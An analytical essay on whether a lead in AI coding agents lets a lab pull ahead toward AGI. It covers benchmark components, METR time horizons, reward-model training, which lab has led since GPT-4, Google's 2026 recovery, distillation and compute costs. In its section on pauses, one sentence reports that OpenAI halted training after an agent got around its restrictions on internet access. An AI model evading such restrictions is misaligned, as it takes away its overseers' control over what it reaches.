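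Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines how models differ apart from general capability. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of benchmark scores that best account for the variation between models. The first sum gives similar positive weights to all the main benchmarks and captures about half of the variation, so the essay calls it general capability. The second gives positive weights to agent tasks, such as operating a desktop computer or working in a simulated company, and negative weights to understanding video, other visual tasks and the hardest mathematics. The essay calls this second sum "Claudiness" because the five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude.

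The essay describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on every task, so a lab that raises it improves at all of them. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them only because labs pay to train each one. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

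This evidence is only slight because the second component is borderline significant and the method had to fill in many missing scores. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding test, is not among the benchmarks with the largest weights in that component, so the pattern concerns agent work more than programming. The five models date from June 2024 to May 2025, and the newest one mentioned in Epoch AI's later study of correlations is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. Neither analysis shows whether Anthropic's 2026 models have the same weaknesses.

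If each skill has to be trained separately, a lead in coding would do little to improve a model's other abilities directly. The lab would have to rely on its coding models to speed up research on those abilities, one at a time.

### How long a task models can handle in different fields

METR's time horizon gives a rough measure of how far one skill lags behind another, which a ranking does not show. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated it for nine benchmarks, mostly from published scores.

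| Field | Horizon in 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Programming was therefore not unusual among intellectual tasks with clear answers. Computer use was improving at a similar rate from a much lower level. Closing a 50-fold gap takes between five and six doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Models might therefore gain general office skills later than coding skills, but similar growth rates do not show that progress in code caused the progress elsewhere.

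Part of the gap may also matter less than it seems, because an agent can use code as a tool for other tasks even if training on code teaches it nothing else. One computer-use benchmark study attributed 75 per cent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, and an agent that can write a program to rename a thousand files does not have to click on them. Interconnects predicted in 2025 that people would come to see coding agents as doing far more than writing code. Its author had already given such agents his archive of articles and used them as editorial assistants.

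The figures in the table are old. The last update listed in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is from May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Those measurements cover mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR still refers readers to the 2025 comparison for other fields. If horizons in software were still 40 to 100 times as long as those in computer use, a model with a 16-hour horizon in software would manage computer-use tasks of only 10 to 24 minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its benchmarks left out most of the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

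### Work without an automatic check

Much general work has no automatic check like the tests for a program. This is mainly an objection to transfer, because habits that a model learns from automatic checks may not help without them. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this objection in *Where and What to Reward?*, using a model with four billion parameters. They trained copies of the model on 5,000 prompts each, with rewards either from a program that checked whether an answer was correct or from a reward model, trained on human preferences, that scored the whole response.

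| Training | Mathematics | Code | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |

The objection is partly right. Training on checkable mathematics improved conversation much less than training on conversation did. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from several fields, scored only 30.3 on conversation. But a lab can train on work that has no automatic check if it has a good enough substitute, and in this experiment training on such work improved code as much as training on mathematics did. Yin and colleagues did not train on code. Another language model judged the conversations, and an answer that people like may not be sound advice.

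Results from stronger models show a similar divide. Hu and colleagues cite scores of 100 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro on a 2025 mathematics competition and about 93 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro on graduate-level science questions. Frontier models are clearly good at more than code, but both tests have answer keys. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. Models also fell short in Epoch AI's more recent trial, which tested them on Epoch's own work.

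The lack of a check also slows the research route, because a lab cannot quickly tell whether a change made its model better at legal work. The lab can hire lawyers to grade the model's answers, and its coding agents can help turn those grades into a reward model. But the agents save little of the lawyers' time, so they give the lab less of an advantage as more of the work depends on human judgement.

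### Whether language models can get there at all

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, the French magazine Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that predicting text does not give a system the understanding of the physical world that people and animals use to plan, and he favours models that learn from video and other sensory data. Hassabis has milder doubts and thinks AGI may need one or two more breakthroughs. Brin thinks Transformers could be enough with some modifications.

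Current results do not settle whether LeCun is right. Self-driving improved the most slowly of the fields in METR's comparison, which seems to support him, but Tesla's system is not a language model. High scores in science and mathematics do not refute him either, because a model can answer exam questions without being able to plan in an unfamiliar situation. AGI as defined here covers only intellectual work, so a language model that could not drive or cook might still qualify. LeCun's objection would still apply if intellectual work requires the same understanding of the world as driving and cooking.

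If he is right, transfer cannot produce AGI, because training on code would never give a language model what it lacks. Coding agents could still help a lab reach AGI through research, since they can write and test the software for a different kind of model too. But the feedback loop would be weaker, because progress on the new model would not improve the agents until that model could do research itself. The lab would also have to find the right design, and agents have so far been poor at this kind of open-ended research. A rival with weaker coding agents but a better idea could therefore reach AGI first.

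## How long leads last and what a coding lead can buy

A lab whose coding models speed up its research still has to stay ahead until it reaches AGI. In early 2023, Anthropic predicted in a pitch document for investors that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to AIwire (2023). TechCrunch had obtained the document. Anthropic was trying to raise $300 million, so it had an obvious reason to promise a lasting advantage. Nobody can fully test the prediction yet, because it also covers models that labs haven't trained. But such a lead should have begun to show by late 2026, and there is no sign of one in the public record.

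### The record since GPT-4

Epoch AI measured how long each model held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 stayed there longest, at 98 days.

Seven weeks understates how long a company can lead, because the count starts again when a company replaces its own model. Grouping the leading models by company gives longer periods:

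| Company at the top | Models | From | Time at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 12 weeks |
| OpenAI | o1-mini, o1 | September 2024 | 28 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | o3 to GPT-5 Pro | April 2025 | 31 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 weeks |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro | December 2025 | About 26 weeks, to June 2026 |

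OpenAI therefore led for all but about six weeks of those last 21 months, but many of the margins were tiny. Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within measurement error. On 5 February 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that scored 155.9 and 155.6. In June, ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, but GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead in the scores from Epoch AI's study of leads.

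If Fable 5 did take the lead, it was the first Anthropic model to do so since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For almost two years, the company best known for coding did not have the model with the best general score. Defenders of the claim can answer that coding agents did little for research until late 2025, when METR's measurements begin to show a faster pace at Anthropic. If so, most of the record is irrelevant, and the events of 2026 are a better test.

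Labs outside the leading group have stayed behind, but not by much. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The gap averaged 8 points, slightly more than in October 2025. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. This is longer than the four-month lag, probably because the top score rises in jumps. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven months.

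A weaker version of Anthropic's prediction, in which a few companies pull away from all the others, fits these data better. Every leader in the table comes from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. But when Meta's Muse Spark came out in April 2026, it was only about 3 points below the leading model, which put it roughly three months behind.

The order kept changing after June. A dashboard by Globaia, which uses Epoch AI's data, shows that the record has passed from one lab to another 12 times since GPT-4 and lists a top score of 174. The forecasting company FutureSearch says major releases usually come two to six weeks apart. By late November Google was back among the leaders, after a year in which it had fallen behind mainly in coding.

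### The coding race of 2026

Google and OpenAI began 2026 trying to catch up with Anthropic in coding. OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, to free computing power for training and running other models, The Decoder reports. It also combined ChatGPT, its Codex coding agent and its web browser in a single application, according to Mint. Google put Sebastian Borgeaud, who had run pre-training for Gemini, in charge of its new coding team, and ranked its teams by how much they used Jetski, its own coding tool.

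For several months this seemed to achieve little. Google delayed its next flagship model by two months because it still lagged in internal tests of coding and other skills, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*. In August Koray Kavukcuoglu replaced Demis Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind, and the analysis firm SemiAnalysis wrote Gemini off, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, as reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) cites a Financial Times finding that the models competed with rivals at the top of industry benchmarks.

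Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement had helped produce the better models and the faster releases, but he gave no details of how Google does it. He also credited Google's own chips and data centres, and investments that DeepMind had made six or seven months earlier. Those investments date from about April or May, when Google set up the coding team, but he did not say that the team was one of them.

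Google's use of AI grew over those months. The News International reports that AI did roughly three quarters or more of the work in 44 per cent of the lab's code changes in April and 91 per cent in September. People still had to give repeated guidance or contributions in about 88 per cent of changes. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's code in September. The two companies count differently, but any large difference in how much they relied on AI for coding had apparently disappeared by September.

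A simpler explanation for at least part of the recovery is a larger training run. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 as the company's largest pre-training run so far, according to Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. A bigger run would have improved Gemini even if Google's engineers had written all their code by hand. The only AI contribution Google has publicly measured is small. AlphaEvolve, an agent built on Gemini, sped up a piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, which shortened training by about 1 per cent. By the share-of-time formula, that piece had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time.

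The episode is good evidence that a lab can recover from a coding deficit. If better agents gave Anthropic a strongly compounding advantage, Google should have fallen further behind between April and November. Instead, it gained ground on public benchmarks while its own researchers thought a competitor had the better tools. Perhaps a lab needs good coding agents to keep up but gains little from having the best ones.

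The comparison is weaker evidence on whether coding leads matter. Two of the richest companies in the industry moved people and chips into coding, which shows that their managers thought these leads mattered, but they also wanted to sell coding tools. The comparison also covers only released models, so Google may have matched what Anthropic sells while Anthropic moved further ahead with unreleased models.

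### How rivals catch up

Methods spread even when labs try to keep them secret. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 and gave few details of how it had trained them. Anthropic had a reasoning model by February 2025, and a month later Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place on Epoch AI's index. So the most important new method of recent years gave its inventor a lead of about six months. Once a rival knows a method works, it can commit computing power to finding it without first having to decide whether the search is worthwhile. If the method is published, the rival doesn't have to search at all and can catch up even faster.

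People also carry knowledge between labs. In August 2026, Gemini's two original technical leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left Google to found a company. Former employees may not take code with them, but they remember which ideas failed, and labs rarely publish their failures. Most changes that look promising at small scale fail at large scale, so knowing which ones failed can save a competitor a lot of compute.

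A rival can also train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation. The rival sends the leader's model many questions or tasks and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This transfers what the model can do without revealing how the leader built it, though the copy is usually somewhat worse than the original. Code suits distillation unusually well because the rival can run each program and discard the ones that fail, so its model trains on fewer wrong answers than the leader's model gave.

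The leading lab earns revenue when others distill its models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* lists how much revenue Anthropic earns from distillation among the open questions about its planned share sale. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation, but this is difficult because a request for training data can look much like any other programming task.

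Stealing a model's weights would immediately give a rival an exact copy, even of a model the leader has never sold. The rival would still need chips to run it, and would have to steal again to keep up, because the weights don't contain the training data or methods. An American company that stole from another would also risk ruinous lawsuits, so the threat comes more from governments and criminals than from competing labs.

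A lab that pays to use the leader's coding agents gets nearly as much help from them as the leader does. As in the two-lab example, the rival can then finish closer behind the leader than if neither lab had used AI. However, the rival has to send its most valuable code to a competitor's servers, and the agents may not suit that code.

A lab that owns a model can also decide what its customers get. According to the research firm Sacra, Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 has different safeguards and goes only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic also restricts the use of its strongest model in AI research. Such a restriction loses some sales, but it slows rivals in AI research, the work that a coding lead is supposed to speed up.

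Finally, a lab can catch up by using more chips, which requires no access to the leader's knowledge. Gemini 4 may be an example.

### What preserves a lead

The public record may misrepresent leads because labs use their best models before releasing them. FutureSearch notes that competitors openly hold back stronger models for internal research. Anthropic's staff, for example, could already use the three unreleased models in METR's investigation. If a lab uses each model internally for three months before selling it, a competitor that rents its agents always works with tools three months old.

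Secrecy about methods also helps a lab keep its lead, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for removing so much from METR's report. Secrecy works best for the many small adjustments that nobody outside the lab can see. A major new ability is harder to protect because others can see from the product that it is possible, as OpenAI found with reasoning models.

Faster progress also turns the same delay into a larger gap in ability, as in the growth models. At 14 index points a year, a lab that is four months behind trails by 4.7 points. At double that pace, it trails by 9.3. Whether the larger gap is harder to close depends on whether the leader sells its model. If it does, the follower has a much better model to learn from and a much better coding agent than before, so a larger gap also means more to copy. If the leader keeps the model in-house, the follower has to close the larger gap without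 that help.

A lab that expects its models to improve themselves has a reason to stop selling its best ones. So far, labs have mostly kept selling them because the revenue pays for their chips.

### Coding revenue and the compute it buys

Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. These totals cover everything the company sells, but coding is probably a large part, since spending on Claude Code rose steeply at the firm He and colleagues studied.

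Anthropic's growth was already slowing, from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Nolan (2026), citing the company's share prospectus, reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that it also went from an operating profit of nearly $1 billion to an operating loss of $567 million. The main cause was compute, $5 billion of which Anthropic had secured through short-term deals that cost considerably more than multi-year contracts. Its computing and infrastructure expenses were about $10 billion for the quarter, or nearly 60 per cent of revenue.

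The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on compute, under contracts that run as far as 2045. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists up to five gigawatts of capacity from Amazon, another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and chips in two SpaceX data centres. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Few lenders or suppliers would have signed such contracts with a company without a fast-growing product.

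A coding lead is valuable even if compute is what limits AI research, because the revenue from coding agents can buy more compute. With Ho and Whitfill's two-thirds weight on compute, better agents that give a lab 20 per cent more research labour raise its research effort by 6 per cent. If the revenue from those agents buys 20 per cent more research compute, the effort rises by 13 per cent. In the extreme case, where chips are short and labour cannot replace them at all, the extra labour adds nothing and the extra compute adds the full 20 per cent. So the more compute limits research, the more of a coding lead's value comes from the revenue it earns rather than the programming the agents do.

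Revenue also pays for staff. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent, to roughly 5,300, in the year to September. That hiring may explain part of the company's acceleration.

But much of the compute that customers pay for goes to serving them. Epoch AI estimates that demand for running models is growing much faster than the world's capacity to run them. A lab with a popular coding agent must therefore keep choosing whether to use its compute to serve customers or run experiments, and each dollar of sales funds much less than a dollar of research.

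Google does not need coding revenue to pay for chips. Its parent company, Alphabet, expects to spend around $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, about three times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Alphabet's figure includes equipment for its other products and for cloud customers, so less is available for Gemini. Reuters' sources described tension between DeepMind and Google's cloud division over the supply of chips. OpenAI seems to have been short of chips too, since it gave up Sora to free compute. Anthropic's success in coding has paid for it to compete with much richer companies, but has not brought it close to a decisive lead.

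Some of those competitors also supply Anthropic. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so part of what programmers pay for Claude goes to the company that builds Gemini. SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI, charges Anthropic $1.25 billion a month for compute under a contract that runs to May 2029, according to the investment firm InterCapital. That is about a fifth of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, so SpaceX could take away a sizeable part of Anthropic's compute, though it would lose the income.

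Customers might leave too. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that people "were prepared to move to different platforms" when they saw something that worked better. He was promoting a new product, and Anthropic's figures suggest that its customers are staying for now, since existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. But Anthropic had a strong claim to the best coding agents during that year. If programmers do switch to whatever works best, a lab could lose the revenue soon after losing the lead, while its contracts for compute would run on for years.

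### What labs learn from use

A popular coding agent also produces data. The record of a session includes what the programmer asked for, whether the tests passed, and whether the programmer kept the change or undid it. A lab could use these records to find where its agents fail, or to reward the next model for work that people accept. The best agent would attract the most users and so produce the most data, so a lead in coding could reinforce itself even without any speed-up in research.

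Google has the permissions it would need for this. Xataka reports that Google trains on Gemini chats when users leave their history on, and that it treats tasks in Antigravity, its coding platform, similarly unless users turn off usage data reporting. Little public evidence shows how much this kind of data improves a frontier model.

The effect may well be modest. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, whose contracts often forbid a supplier to train on their code. Records of ordinary use also contain many easy and repetitive tasks, whereas a model needs tasks just beyond its ability. Any well-funded rival could commission such tasks, since Mehta and colleagues needed only 1,700.

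### Pauses and slowdowns

Pauses, as well as competition, can end a lead. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training of its most capable models and stop running them with tools, after an agent had got around its restrictions on internet access. If a lab is four weeks ahead and stops for two while its rivals continue, it loses half its lead. If AI has made the lab twice as fast, it misses as much progress in those two weeks as it used to make in four. If it also stops running its most capable models with tools, it can't use them as coding agents, so it has to fall back on older models for its research and loses the advantage that the claim depends on.

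A lead can also give a lab time for safety work. A lab that is three months ahead can spend up to three months on it without falling behind its rivals. A safety-minded company might give this as one reason for trying to get ahead.

A joint slowdown, of the kind Dario Amodei called for that month, would affect leads differently depending on its terms. If all labs paused their large training runs at once, their finished models would stay in the same order, but research would continue. The lab with the best agents could keep testing ideas in small experiments and start its next large run with more of them, while its rivals used the time to work out what it already knew. If the labs instead agreed on a maximum pace, the fastest would reach that limit first, and slower labs would then fall behind more slowly than before. A company that expects to be overtaken within weeks would give up little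 under either agreement, but one that believes its lead has begun to compound would give up far more, and its consent would matter most.
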